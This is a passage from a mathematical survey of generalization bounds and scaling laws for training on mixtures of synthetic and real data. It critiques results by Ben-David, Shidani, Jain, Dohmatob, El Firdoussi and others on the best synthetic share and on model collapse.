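| 156 | 0.61 | 0.111 | 0.22 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.103 | 0.57 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.089 | 0.86 | 0.085 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.080 | 1 | 0.080 |

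The pooled bound peaks at 156 synthetic examples, which equals the cut-off for real examples only by coincidence. It does not fall back below 0.100 until there are more than 1,500. Pooling 1,000 synthetic examples therefore gives a worse bound than using none. If the weight can be chosen freely, the same 1,000 examples improve the bound. The exact weight matters little, since any value between 0.4 and 0.7 gives a bound of at most 0.094.

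Pooling fails here because each extra synthetic example reduces the weight on the real ones. In the example, the first 156 synthetic ones add bias faster than they reduce noise. After that, the bias levels off towards its maximum of 0.08, and the noise falls faster than the bias rises.

### Where the middle optimum comes from

Free weights alone are not enough to put the best share between 0 and 1. Shidani and colleagues first derive a different bound, by taking separate guarantees for the two samples and averaging them:

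$$R_T(h)\le\hat R_M(h)+(1-\theta)\frac{c}{\sqrt{m_T}}+\theta\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{m_S}}+D\right).$$

For given sample sizes, the added terms are linear in $\theta$, so the best share is 0 or 1 even though the learner may choose any weight. With 1,000 synthetic examples, the real sample contributes 0.100 and the synthetic sample 0.112, so the best share is 0. With 2,500 or more synthetic examples, the best share is 1.

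This version adds the two samples' errors as if both were always at their worst in the same direction. But the samples are independent, so their errors partly cancel, and the square root of the sum of squares accounts for this. A mixture of the two can therefore be less noisy than either one. As the synthetic sample grows without limit, its noise disappears, leaving nothing to cancel. The free-weight bound is then also linear in $\theta$, so the best share in the last row of the table is 1.

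The same appendix contains a formula whose optimum is at an intermediate $\theta$. It replaces the averaged noise with $c$ divided by the square root of an "effective sample size", $(1-\theta)m_T+\theta m_S$. This step doesn't preserve the upper bound, because the replacement is never larger than the averaged noise and can be far smaller. With half the weight on 100 real examples, the noise is at least 0.05 in both valid bounds, but in this formula it approaches 0 as the number of synthetic examples grows.

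Shidani and colleagues also give a finite "balance point" for pooled data, meant to equate noise and bias. In the example, it falls at 525 synthetic examples, but the noise there is 0.040 and the bias is 0.067. The bound is their sum, 0.107, which is worse than the bound with no synthetic data. In general, the point where noise equals bias need not minimize their sum.

In the example, adding synthetic examples to the pool makes the bound rise and then fall. The error curves that Shidani and colleagues report from experiments fall and then rise. Both can be correct, since an upper bound needn't have the same shape as the error it limits, but the difference makes the pooled bound a poor guide to how much synthetic data to add. They therefore analyse particular learning algorithms, for which an intermediate amount of synthetic data is optimal.

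### How much the constants matter

The cut-off $c^2/D^2$ looks like a practical rule. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate it with a VC dimension of 1,601 and a discrepancy of 0.715, chosen to resemble their task of classifying product reviews with a linear model. They set $c^2$ to the VC dimension and get a cut-off of about 3,130 real examples.

That calculation drops the constants and logarithms in Theorem 3. With them included, the cut-off at 95% confidence is more than 300,000, a hundred times higher. At 3,130 real examples and no source data, the theorem's bound on the excess error is about 12, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are much too small for meaningful numbers and use the formula only for its shape. The cut-off depends on the constants, but the formula's qualitative predictions, such as a larger synthetic share when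 real data are scarcer, hold for any choice of them.

### Several generators

With several sources, the noise again depends on each source's squared weight divided by its sample size. Ben-David and colleagues give two versions of the bias. One averages the discrepancies between each source and the target. The other measures the discrepancy between the combined sources and the target, which can be much smaller.

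Suppose one generator draws only cats and another only dogs, and real pictures are an even mix of the two. If each generator is otherwise perfect, its total variation distance from the target is 0.5, but an equal mixture of their output matches the target exactly. The second version accounts for this advantage of mixing. But it requires a single model that does well on both the combined sources and the target, while the first version allows a different model for each pairing of a source with the target.

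### A bound for wide neural networks

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues also takes a weighted average of the discrepancies, and adds a term for how hard the labels are to learn. They present it as a bound for large language models. Let $n$ be the total number of training examples, of which a share $\theta$ are synthetic. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)\le{}&(1-\theta)\hat R_T(h)+\theta\hat R_S(h)+(1-\theta)\hat D_{\text{real}}+\theta\hat D_{\text{syn}}\\
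&+2B\sqrt{\frac{r^\top K^{-1}r}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\max(\theta,1-\theta)\ln(8/\delta)}{n}}+\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

- The first two terms are the training loss on the real and synthetic examples.
- $\hat D_{\text{real}}$ and $\hat D_{\text{syn}}$ are the discrepancies of the two training samples from a test sample, over a chosen class of functions of the input.
- $K$ is the neural tangent kernel at the start of training. Its entry for a pair of examples is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output on those examples with respect to its parameters. A large entry means that a training step on one example also changes the output on the other. $B$ limits the size of the gradients.
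- $r$ lists the differences between the labels and the untrained network's outputs. The term $r^\top K^{-1}r$ is large when fitting the labels requires changes that gradient descent makes only slowly.
- The next term is sampling noise.
- $\varepsilon$ collects more sampling noise, a term that shrinks as the network gets wider, and the joint error of the mixture and the target.

The proof has the gap described earlier, where it takes a Lipschitz constant out of a signed difference. The setting it assumes is also very different from a language model's. The theorem covers a network with a single output between 0 and 1, trained by gradient descent on squared loss, and requires the network's width to exceed an unspecified threshold. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token and is usually trained on cross-entropy.

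For a fixed $n$ and given discrepancies, the bias is linear in $\theta$, so synthetic data help mainly by increasing $n$. The noise term is smallest for an even mixture, but only because the proof handles the two samples separately. With Hoeffding's inequality for the pooled sample, an even mixture has no such advantage.

Wang and colleagues leave $\varepsilon$ out of their score for valuing data because they regard it as the same for every contributor. But the joint error in $\varepsilon$ depends on the labels in each data set. If one contributor mislabels a third of the examples, the joint error can rise while the discrepancies, which depend only on inputs, stay the same. Measuring that rise requires labels from the target.

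### Local differences in predictions

A handful of real examples per label is too few to reliably estimate a discrepancy over a whole class of models. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, 2025) replaces this discrepancy with differences between the predictions of the single model being evaluated, within small regions of the input space.

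Divide the inputs into $k$ regions. In region $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of the real examples and $q_i$ the share of the synthetic ones, and let $\hat R_i$ be the average loss on the real examples there. Three further quantities measure how much the model's output varies within the region:

- $\Delta_i$ is the average distance between its outputs on a synthetic and a real example;
- $\rho_i^S$ is the average distance between its outputs on a synthetic example and on a fresh synthetic input;
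- $\rho_i^T$ is the same for a real example and a fresh real input.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant $L_p$ in the prediction, their Theorem 3.3 is

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)\le{}&R_S(h)+L_p\sum_i\big[q_i(\Delta_i+\rho_i^S)+p_i\rho_i^T\big]+\sum_i(p_i-q_i)\hat R_i\\
&+\left(\frac1{\sqrt{m_T}}+\frac1{\sqrt{m_S}}\right)\sqrt{2k\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)},
\end{aligned}$$

where the sums run over the regions that contain real examples, each of which must also contain a synthetic one. The terms follow a chain of replacements. Going from fresh real inputs to the real examples costs $\rho_i^T$. Changing the frequencies of the regions from real to synthetic costs $(p_i-q_i)\hat R_i$. Going from real to synthetic examples costs $\Delta_i$, and from those to fresh synthetic inputs $\rho_i^S$.

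Nguyen and colleagues conclude that synthetic examples should be close to real ones and varied enough to make the model's output stable around them. They add that the synthetic and real distributions can be far apart as long as the model behaves similarly on both and has low loss on the synthetic data.

This last claim needs a condition on the labels. Suppose the loss is the absolute loss, there is one region, every synthetic label is 0 and every real label is 1. A model that always predicts 0 treats all inputs alike, so $\Delta_i$, $\rho_i^S$ and $\rho_i^T$ are all zero, and so is its synthetic risk. With a million examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.006, but the target risk is 1. This example satisfies the Lipschitz assumption in its usual sense, because the absolute loss is Lipschitz in the prediction for any fixed label. But similar predictions imply similar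 losses only if the labels agree too, so each region should contain a single label. Without that condition, using the theorem can lead to the same mistake as matching learned features.

Few-shot data also make the sampling term large. It is 0.90 with 16 real examples in four regions and unlimited synthetic data. Nguyen and colleagues say that the bound isn't very tight, grows with $\sqrt k$, and can't capture local behaviour when there is only one real example. Estimating $\rho_i^T$ takes additional real inputs in each region, which need labels only to confirm that the region contains only one label.

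As both samples grow, their Corollary 3.5 bounds an average of the real loss in each region, weighted by that region's probability under the *synthetic* distribution. It no longer bounds the target risk. If the regions in the mail example are the three kinds of mail, this average is 0.037, and the filter's target risk is 0.094.

### Choosing weights to reduce the discrepancy

Giving all synthetic examples the same weight ignores that some resemble real data more than others. Importance weighting accounts for this by weighting each example by the density ratio, which requires the synthetic distribution to cover the real one. Mansour and colleagues instead choose weights for the source examples that minimize the discrepancy distance between the weighted sample and a sample of unlabelled target inputs.

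For the 0-1 loss, each pair of models disagrees on some region $a$. If $q_i$ is the weight of source example $i$, the weights solve

$$\min_{q,\,t}\ t\quad\text{such that}\quad\Big|\hat T(a)-\sum_{i\in a}q_i\Big|\le t\ \text{ for every region }a,$$

where $\hat T(a)$ is the fraction of the target sample in $a$, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. All the constraints are linear in the weights, so this is a linear program, though the number of distinct regions can be very large. For squared loss, Mansour and colleagues show that the problem is a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

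With linear models and squared loss, the loss between the models $v\cdot x$ and $v'\cdot x$ is $((v-v')\cdot x)^2$, whose average depends only on the second moments of the inputs. The source weights are therefore chosen to match the target's second moments as closely as possible. Suppose half the source inputs are at 1, half are at 3, and all target inputs are at 2. The average of $x^2$ is 5 for the source and 4 for the target. Giving the inputs at 1 a total weight of 5/8 and those at 3 a total weight of 3/8 lowers the source average to 4, which makes the discrepancy distance zero. No density ratio exists here, because the source and target share no inputs.

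Whether the weighting helps depends on the labels. If they follow a linear rule, both weighted and unweighted training find it. If the label is $x^2/9$, the best slope for the target is 0.22, but unweighted training gives 0.31 and weighted training gives 0.30. The weighted slope is still far from the best one, even though the discrepancy is zero, because no model in $H$ fits the rule. Unlabelled target inputs are usually easy to get, but practitioners lack evidence that one model in $H$ fits both the training and target labels.

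### Choosing the weights and the model together

Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, study a learner who has a moderate number of labelled target examples and many more from elsewhere. Every example in the combined sample gets its own weight $q_i$. If the weights are fixed in advance and add up to 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in $H$ satisfies

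$$R_T(h)\le\sum_i q_i\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)+\theta D^++\mathcal R_q+\|q\|_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the total weight on source examples, and $D^+$ is the largest amount by which any model's target risk exceeds its source risk. $\mathcal R_q$ is the Rademacher complexity of the loss class with the weights $q_i$ in place of $1/m$. The last term contains $\|q\|_2$, the square root of the sum of squared weights, so $1/\|q\|_2^2$ acts as an effective sample size. When the weights are equal within each group, the last term is the same as the earlier noise term. In the example of 100 real and 1,000 synthetic examples, the best synthetic share, 0.57, gives an effective sample size of 460.

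Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Some model in $H$ has a target risk at least as large as its weighted training loss plus $\theta D^+$, up to the noise. Any bound of this form that covers all of $H$ must therefore include the discrepancy. But this model is the worst one in the class, and training may never select it.

Requiring the weights to be fixed in advance is a real restriction, since anyone using the bound wants to choose them after seeing the data. A second theorem allows this for all weights within distance 1 of a reference choice, measured by the sum of absolute differences. The natural reference gives equal weight to the target examples and none to the source examples. Moving a share $\theta$ of the weight to the source gives a distance of $2\theta$, and a simplified version of the theorem adds a penalty of six times the distance, or $12\theta$. Once the source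 has a twelfth of the weight, the guarantee is therefore 1 or more and rules nothing out. A share of 0.57 gives a distance of 1.14, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A learner choosing a single common share can get a tighter bound by listing 100 candidate shares beforehand and applying the first theorem to each with $\delta/100$ in place of $\delta$. At 95% confidence, this makes the last term about 1.6 times larger and leaves the other terms unchanged.

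Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm chooses the model and the weights together. It minimizes the weighted loss, with the discrepancy added to the loss of every source example, plus penalties for complex models, uneven weights and distance from the reference. A source example that the current model fits badly gets less weight, which can remove mislabelled data. An earlier method, which first minimizes the discrepancy and then trains the model, can't do this because it sets the weights without using the training loss. Awasthi and colleagues point out that it may also put much of the weight on a few examples, which leaves a small effective sample. But the joint problem is harder to solve because it isn't convex in the model and the weights together, and choosing the sizes of the penalties requires labelled target data.

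### Estimating the discrepancy from few real examples

The decision to use synthetic data comes down to whether $D$ is smaller than $c/\sqrt{m_T}$. In the example, the discrepancy is 0.08 and the threshold 0.100. But estimating $D$ requires real labels, and the guarantee for such an estimate allows an error of up to

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{m_T}}+\frac{c}{\sqrt{m_S}},$$

with the same constant $c$ as before. With 100 real and 1,000 synthetic examples this is 0.132, so the guarantee can't distinguish a discrepancy of 0.08 from one of 0.12. Having fewer real examples raises the threshold, but it also raises the error of the estimate by at least as much.

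Unlabelled real inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy distance, but not the joint error $\lambda$. Ben-David and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible for product reviews, arguing that words of praise and blame mean much the same for every product. They concede that someone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source model. Awasthi and colleagues replace the labelled discrepancy with an unlabelled one plus the errors of a reference model on both distributions. For absolute loss, those errors add up to the joint error if the reference model is the best available. A small labelled target sample can help to pick that model.

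The learner could instead choose the share by training with several and comparing their errors on real examples kept out of training. With ten shares and 50 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that all ten error estimates are within 0.245 of the true errors, at 95% confidence. That margin is much larger than the 0.008 by which the best share improves the bound in the example.

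## Models in which the best mixture can be calculated

The bounds for mixtures hold for every model in a class, including models that training would never select, and the best synthetic share they give depends on a constant that nobody knows precisely. If we fix one learning algorithm and a simple description of the data, we can often calculate the target risk itself, constants included. The result is less general, since a formula for least squares on normally distributed inputs may not describe a neural network trained on photographs.

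### Estimating a mean

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, start with about the simplest learning problem there is. Real examples are vectors with $d$ coordinates, normally distributed around a mean $\mu_T$ with variance 1 in each coordinate. Synthetic examples have the mean $\mu_S$. The learner estimates $\mu_T$ by giving weight $\theta$ to the average of the synthetic sample and $1-\theta$ to that of the real one. With $\Delta^2=\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2$, the expected squared error is

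$$\theta^2\Delta^2+d\left(\frac{\theta^2}{m_S}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2}{m_T}\right).$$

The noise again depends on the sum of squared weights, but the bias is now proportional to $\theta^2$. A little synthetic weight therefore reduces the noise in proportion to $\theta$ and costs almost nothing in bias, so the best share is never exactly zero:

$$\theta^*=\frac{d/m_T}{\Delta^2+d/m_S+d/m_T}.$$

The general bound has a cut-off for real data because it adds the worst bias to the worst noise. In an average squared error, noise is as likely to offset the bias as to add to it.

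The next table takes $d=100$ and $\Delta^2=0.05$, with equal numbers of real and synthetic examples.

| Examples of each kind | Error, real data only | Error, pooled equally | Best share | Error at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2000 | 0.1125 | 0.44 | 0.1111 |
| 5,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0225 | 0.22 | 0.0156 |
| 50,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0135 | 0.037 | 0.0019 |
| 500,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0126 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

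Pooling nearly halves the error with 500 examples of each kind, but it cannot bring the error below $0.5^2\times0.05=0.0125$. With the best share the error keeps falling, though in the last row the synthetic data reduce it by less than half a percent.

This model also produces the U-shaped curve that the all-or-nothing bound for pooled data could not. With 5,000 real examples, the error is 0.0200 with no synthetic data, falls to 0.0180 with 1,250 synthetic examples, and rises towards 0.05 as more are added.

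Jain and colleagues point out that the best share lowers the error however far $\mu_S$ is from $\mu_T$. They trace this to Stein's paradox, the statistical result that pulling an average of three or more coordinates towards any fixed point, by the right amount, reduces its expected error. With three or more coordinates, the learner can estimate that amount from the data without knowing $\Delta$. But the error is lower only in comparison with an estimate that isn't pulled towards anything. Pulling the estimate towards zero also lowers the error, and it works better than using the synthetic data whenever $\mu_T$ is closer to zero than to $\mu_S$. A gain from synthetic data therefore doesn't prove that they carry information about the target.

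### A scaling law for surrogate data

For harder problems, Jain and colleagues propose an approximate law with the same structure. Let $e_T(m_T)$ be the excess target risk after training on real data alone, and $e_S(m_S)$ the excess target risk after training on synthetic data alone, with limit $e_S(\infty)$. At synthetic share $\theta$, the excess target risk is approximately

$$\theta^2e_S(\infty)+\Big[\theta^2\big(e_S(m_S)-e_S(\infty)\big)^{1/\beta}+(1-\theta)^2e_T(m_T)^{1/\beta}\Big]^\beta.$$

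The exponent $\beta$ is the rate at which real data reduce the risk, so $e_T(m_T)$ shrinks like $m_T^{-\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ the law reduces to the formula for the mean. The law is useful in practice because it predicts the risk of every mixture from two learning curves, one for each kind of data.

They prove more in some settings than in others. For estimating a long or infinite list of coordinates with a penalty on the later ones, they prove an upper bound of this form and show that for some targets no penalty strength improves on it by more than a constant factor. For smooth regression functions, they prove only the upper bound, in an idealized version where the learner observes the function everywhere through noise. For ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), they derive the exact risk when the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion, and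 the law approximates that risk.

The ridge result also holds for almost all shares at once, so a learner can try several shares and pick the one that does best on held-out real data, if there is enough of that data. The law assumes the same exponent for both kinds of data, but Jain and colleagues often observe two somewhat different exponents.

### Kernel regression pulled towards a generator

Shidani and colleagues treat the synthetic data as a form of regularization. Real labels are $f(x)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the generator is a function $g$ that assigns its own label to each input. The learner chooses the function $h$ in a kernel space that minimizes

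$$\frac{1-\theta}{m_T}\sum_{i=1}^{m_T}(y_i-h(x_i))^2+\theta\,\|h-g\|^2.$$

If $g=0$, this is ordinary kernel ridge regression. Otherwise it amounts to ridge regression on what the generator gets wrong, the residuals $y_i-g(x_i)$.

The kernel supplies a list of basis functions with weights $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ that fall towards zero, typically running from smooth functions to rough ones. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the coordinates of $f$ and $g$ in this basis, and let $\eta=\theta/(1-\theta)$ be the ratio of synthetic to real weight. With many real examples, the learned function has on average the coordinates

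$$\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\eta}\,a_j+\frac{\eta}{\mu_j+\eta}\,b_j.$$

Real data thus settle the coordinates with large weights, and the generator fills in the rest. The bias and variance follow:

$$\text{bias}^2=\sum_j\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu_j+\eta}\Big)^2(a_j-b_j)^2,\qquad\text{variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m_T}\sum_j\Big(\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\eta}\Big)^2.$$

Raising $\eta$ increases the bias and reduces the variance, so the error first falls and then rises. With a perfect generator, the bias is zero at any ratio, so the error does not rise.

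To get a rate, Shidani and colleagues assume that $\mu_j$ shrinks like $j^{-2r}$ and measure the generator's flaw by $D_g=\sqrt{\sum_j(a_j-b_j)^2/\mu_j^2}$. Their Theorem 2.2 bounds the error by a constant times

$$\frac{D_g+\sigma^2}{m_T\,\eta^2}+\eta^{\,2-1/(4r)}D_g.$$

Setting $\eta=m_S/m_T$ and minimizing the bound shows that the best number of synthetic examples grows like $m_T^{(12r-1)/(16r-1)}$. The paper gives the power as $(12r+1)/(16r+1)$ because of a sign error in the algebra. For $r=1$ the correct power is 11/15 and the paper's is 13/17. With either power, doubling the real data multiplies the best synthetic count by about 1.7.

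Both powers describe the bound, not the error. For small $\eta$, the sums for bias and variance behave like $\eta^2D_g^2$ and $\eta^{-1/(2r)}/m_T$. Minimizing their total gives the power $(2r+1)/(4r+1)$, which is 3/5 for $r=1$, or a factor of about 1.5 each time the real data double. In the mean-estimation example, the best pooled count falls from 1,250 to 1,111 when the real data double from 5,000 to 10,000. The best *share* falls as real data accumulate in all of these calculations, but the exact power is too sensitive to the assumptions to use for planning how much to generate.

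The bound also has a problem with units. If the difference between $f$ and $g$ doubles, the squared bias quadruples but $D_g$ only doubles, so no single constant makes the bound valid for all generators. The recommended ratio also depends on $\sigma^2/D_g$, which changes if we express the labels in centimetres instead of metres. Shidani and colleagues acknowledge that their result is sensitive to scale. On one image data set, their formula gives a recommended ratio of 1.96 for raw colour values and 0.12 after normalization.

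### Synthetic data without limit

Shidani and colleagues replace the synthetic sample by its average over infinitely many examples, so the synthetic data add no noise of their own and $m_S$ sets only the weight of the generator. This simplification increases the error only slightly in the mean-estimation example. Ignoring the synthetic noise would lead us to pool 2,000 synthetic examples instead of 1,250 with the 5,000 real ones, which raises the error from 0.0180 to 0.0184.

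The choice of norm matters more. Training on infinitely many noiseless synthetic examples would penalize the average squared difference between $h$ and $g$, whereas the analysis penalizes their distance in the kernel space. An appendix justifies this substitution by assuming that the weights $\mu_j$ stay above some positive number, but the theorem assumes that they fall to zero. In a rich kernel space, if only the average squared difference were penalized, $h$ could match $g$ everywhere except for narrow spikes through the real data points, and real data would then hardly affect the target risk. Penalizing the distance in the kernel space rules out such spikes. The results therefore apply to a learner that explicitly regularizes towards a generator, and only loosely to one that pools two data sets.

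### A stability bound with the Wasserstein-2 distance

A second result from Shidani and colleagues covers other model classes. It relies on algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model's loss at any point. A stable model can't have fitted any single example's noise closely. Synthetic data improve stability because the synthetic part of the loss stays the same when a real example changes, which limits how much the trained model changes.

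The models must be Lipschitz, and the loss must curve upward in the prediction at a rate between two positive limits, as squared loss does. Let $R^*$ be the lowest target risk in $H$, and let $d$ now be the intrinsic dimension of the real data, which limits how little probability a small ball around a real input can have. Leaving out constants, the expected target risk is at most

$$R^*+\theta\,W_2+(1-\theta)\left(\frac{R^*}{\theta}+\frac{1}{\theta\,m_T}+W_2\right)^{2/(d+2)},$$

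where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between $S$ and $T$. Synthetic data are again unlimited. If the real training data come from a different distribution than the target, the bound gains $1-\theta$ times the distance between those two.

Even with a perfect generator and $R^*=0$, the guarantee improves slowly with more real data. For $d=10$ the exponent is 1/6, so halving the last term requires 64 times as much.

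The bound is not U-shaped in $\theta$ for small distances, although Shidani and colleagues describe it that way. $W_2$ also appears inside the bracket, and raising a small number to the power 1/6 makes it much larger. With $W_2=0.01$ and all constants equal to 1, the bound is $R^*+0.01$ at $\theta=1$ and at least $R^*+0.23$ at $\theta=0.5$, no matter how many real examples there are. In this example, minimizing the bound would mean discarding the real data. The bound has a minimum at an intermediate share only if $W_2$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the constants, but the theorem applies only when $W_2$ is below another, unspecified threshold.

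### Labels from the wrong rule

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the amount of training data grows while the synthetic share stays fixed. In this paper, "model collapse" means that larger training sets stop reducing the error, whereas the term usually means the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models.

In their basic model, real and synthetic inputs have the same normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. Labels are a linear function of the input plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, but the two kinds of data have different coefficients. Let $c^2$ be the average squared difference between the real and synthetic labels before noise. If least squares runs on $n$ pooled examples and $\phi=d/n$ is below 1, the target error is approximately

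$$\sigma^2\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}+\Big(\theta^2+\theta(1-\theta)\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\Big)c^2.$$

As $n$ grows, $\phi$ goes to zero and the error levels off at $\theta^2c^2$. This is the same floor as in the mean-estimation model.

Even 1% of synthetic data produces a plateau, as Dohmatob and colleagues stress, but the plateau can be very low. With $\theta=0.01$ and $c^2=1$, it is at 0.0001, compared with 1 for training on synthetic data alone. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $d=100$, the ordinary noise term falls to 0.0001 only at about a million examples. If the synthetic examples could be identified, deleting them would remove the plateau and raise the noise term by about 1%.

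To study whether a neural network with many units is affected more or less by synthetic data than a linear model, Dohmatob and colleagues fit least squares to random combinations of the inputs, using the number of combinations to represent the network's size. All parts of the error, including the part due to synthetic data, peak when this number equals the number of examples. Poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, but this can reverse beyond the peak.

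Weighting the two kinds of data separately leads to an apparent disagreement with Jain and colleagues. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that weighting doesn't prevent collapse, because any fixed weight leaves an error and the best weight tends to zero. Jain and colleagues conclude that well-weighted surrogate data generally help. Both statements fit the table for mean estimation, where the best share falls from 0.44 to 0.004 and the error stays below that of real data alone. (The weighted formula that Dohmatob and colleagues print contains an extra factor, the square of the synthetic share by count. With equal weights it contradicts their own result for pooled data, and the calculation by Jain and colleagues gives the correct floor.)

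Another remedy is to train in rounds, with each model labelling the synthetic data for the next. If $E_t$ is the error after round $t$ and $n$ is large, then

$$E_{t+1}\approx\frac{\sigma^2d}{n}+\theta^2E_t.$$

At $\theta=0.5$, each round reduces what remains of the original flaw to a quarter, and the error tends to $\tfrac43\sigma^2d/n$. Training on the real half of the data alone would give $2\sigma^2d/n$, so by the formula, training in rounds should do better. In the simulations, however, training in rounds did consistently worse than the real half alone. A likely reason is that the formula assumes new real examples in every round. If each round reuses the same ones, their noise carries over, and the error tends to $\tfrac83\sigma^2d/n$.

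Models on the internet learn from many other models, not only from their own predecessors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies this case by tracing errors along the paths of a network of models that pass data to one another.

### Random label errors and an imperfect generator

*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) studies classification when the synthetic data has two flaws that least squares on a wrong rule does not capture. Real inputs form two round clouds, one for each label, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The generator estimates the centre and covariance of the clouds from a limited number of real examples and draws new inputs using these estimates. It then gives each input a wrong label with probability $\varepsilon$, and a verifier discards some of the labelled examples. The classifier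 is fitted by ridge regression on the labels and predicts the sign of its output.

Their Theorem 4.2 gives the accuracy when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the examples far outnumber the dimensions for both the generator and the classifier, the accuracy is the best possible as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the data that remain after verification. Random errors shrink the classifier's coefficients without changing their direction, so the predicted signs stay the same.

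Suppose 90% of the examples are synthetic and 60% of those have wrong labels. Wrong labels make up 54% of the total, so the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. A verifier that discards half the mislabelled examples and keeps everything else restores the best possible accuracy. The switch between these two outcomes is abrupt in this limit, but El Firdoussi and colleagues show that accuracy changes gradually when data per dimension is limited.

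If a generator is built from too few real examples, accuracy stays below the best possible however much synthetic data it produces. Let $q$ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of real examples available to the generator. With unlimited synthetic data, correct labels and no ridge penalty, the theorem gives an accuracy of $\Phi(\|\mu\|\sqrt{1-q})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\|\mu\|=0.7$ and $q=0.5$, this is 69%, while the best possible accuracy is 76%.

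The true accuracy is even lower, about 64%, because the generator's estimate of the centre has errors. El Firdoussi and colleagues assume that this estimate becomes exact, but its small errors in the separate coordinates add up to a squared distance of $q$. Generating more examples can't help, since they all come from the same misestimated clouds.

### Missing rare cases

The three-phase lemma by Wang and colleagues concerns synthetic data that are correct but incomplete. They number the facts or cases that a model has to learn, starting with the most common, and assume that case $i$ has probability proportional to $i^{-s}$ under $T$, with $s>1$. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. The generator reproduces the $k$ most common cases in the right proportions and never produces the others, for instance because its sampling method cuts off unlikely outputs. A model's chance of answering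 correctly depends on the case's rank and on whether it occurred in training.

Case $i$ is likely to appear once there are about $i^s$ examples. Both kinds of data contain the $k$ most common cases, so a training set covers them when its size $n$ is about $k^s$. The next rarer case occurs only in the real part, which has $(1-\theta)n$ examples, so it appears when $n$ is about $k^s/(1-\theta)$. The error hardly falls between these two sizes.

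With $k=100$, $s=1.5$ and a synthetic share of 0.9, the breakpoints are

$$100^{1.5}=1{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1{,}000}{0.1}=10{,}000.$$

The error falls quickly up to about 1,000 examples, levels off until about 10,000 and then falls again. The lemma gives these sizes only up to constants. If we make the probabilities add up to 1, we expect the case of rank 100 to appear after about 2,400 examples and the case of rank 101 after about 26,000. About 7.6% of target examples are cases that the generator never produces.

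An experiment that stopped at 10,000 examples would seem to show a permanent plateau. The printed formula for the last phase contains a constant, $k^{1-s}$ (0.1 in this example), that more data would never remove. The lemma's assumptions don't support this constant. If the model correctly answers every case it has seen, its error must tend to zero, because the real data eventually include every case.

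### When more data cannot remove the error

These analyses give different answers to the question of whether a fixed share of flawed data leaves a permanent error.

| Analysis | Flaw in the synthetic data | Permanent error at a fixed share? |
|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Labels follow another linear rule | Yes, $\theta^2c^2$ |
| Jain and colleagues | Different mean | Yes, $\theta^2\Delta^2$ |
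| Shidani and colleagues, kernel regression | Generator is a different function | Yes |
| El Firdoussi and colleagues | Random wrong labels | No, if correct labels are in the majority |
| El Firdoussi and colleagues | Generator built from limited data | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Rare cases missing | No, but rare cases take $1/(1-\theta)$ times as much data |

In the first three rows, reducing the synthetic share at a suitable rate as real data accumulate removes the permanent error. Regularization doesn't remove this error when the share is fixed. In kernel regression, the pull towards the generator itself causes the bias.

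Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the loss function. Suppose real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution but their labels follow different rules, $f_T$ and $f_S$. With squared loss and unlimited data, a flexible model predicts the average label at each input, $(1-\theta)f_T(x)+\theta f_S(x)$. Its target error is $\theta^2$ times the average squared difference between the rules. The floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found therefore doesn't depend on the model being linear.

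With the 0-1 loss, a flexible classifier predicts the more common label at each input. If the labels have no noise, the classifier makes no errors when the synthetic share is 0.4, but at 0.6 it is wrong wherever the rules conflict.

Language models usually train on log loss, for which the floor has an upper bound. A model that fits the mixture perfectly gives every text at least $1-\theta$ times its probability under $T$, so its excess log loss is at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-\theta}$ per text, however bad the synthetic texts are. For a synthetic share of 0.1, this is 0.105, or about 0.0002 per token in a text of 500 tokens. The opening of a text often indicates which source it resembles, and such a model can use this to predict the rest. The regression models can't do this when both sources have the same inputs. The bound on excess log loss assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to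 represent both sources at once.

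## Measured discrepancies and how well they predict target error

Most of the calculations so far start from a known discrepancy. In practice, practitioners have to measure it from samples, and whether the measurement is good enough depends on its purpose. A bound is valid if the target risk stays below the calculated limit, except with the small failure probability that the theorem allows. It is tight if the limit is close to the actual target risk. It ranks correctly if models or data sets with higher values also have higher target risk. A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a limit of 1 on every error rate is valid but ranks nothing, and a score that always equals a tenth of the target risk ranks perfectly but is too low to be a valid bound.

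### Training a classifier to tell source from target

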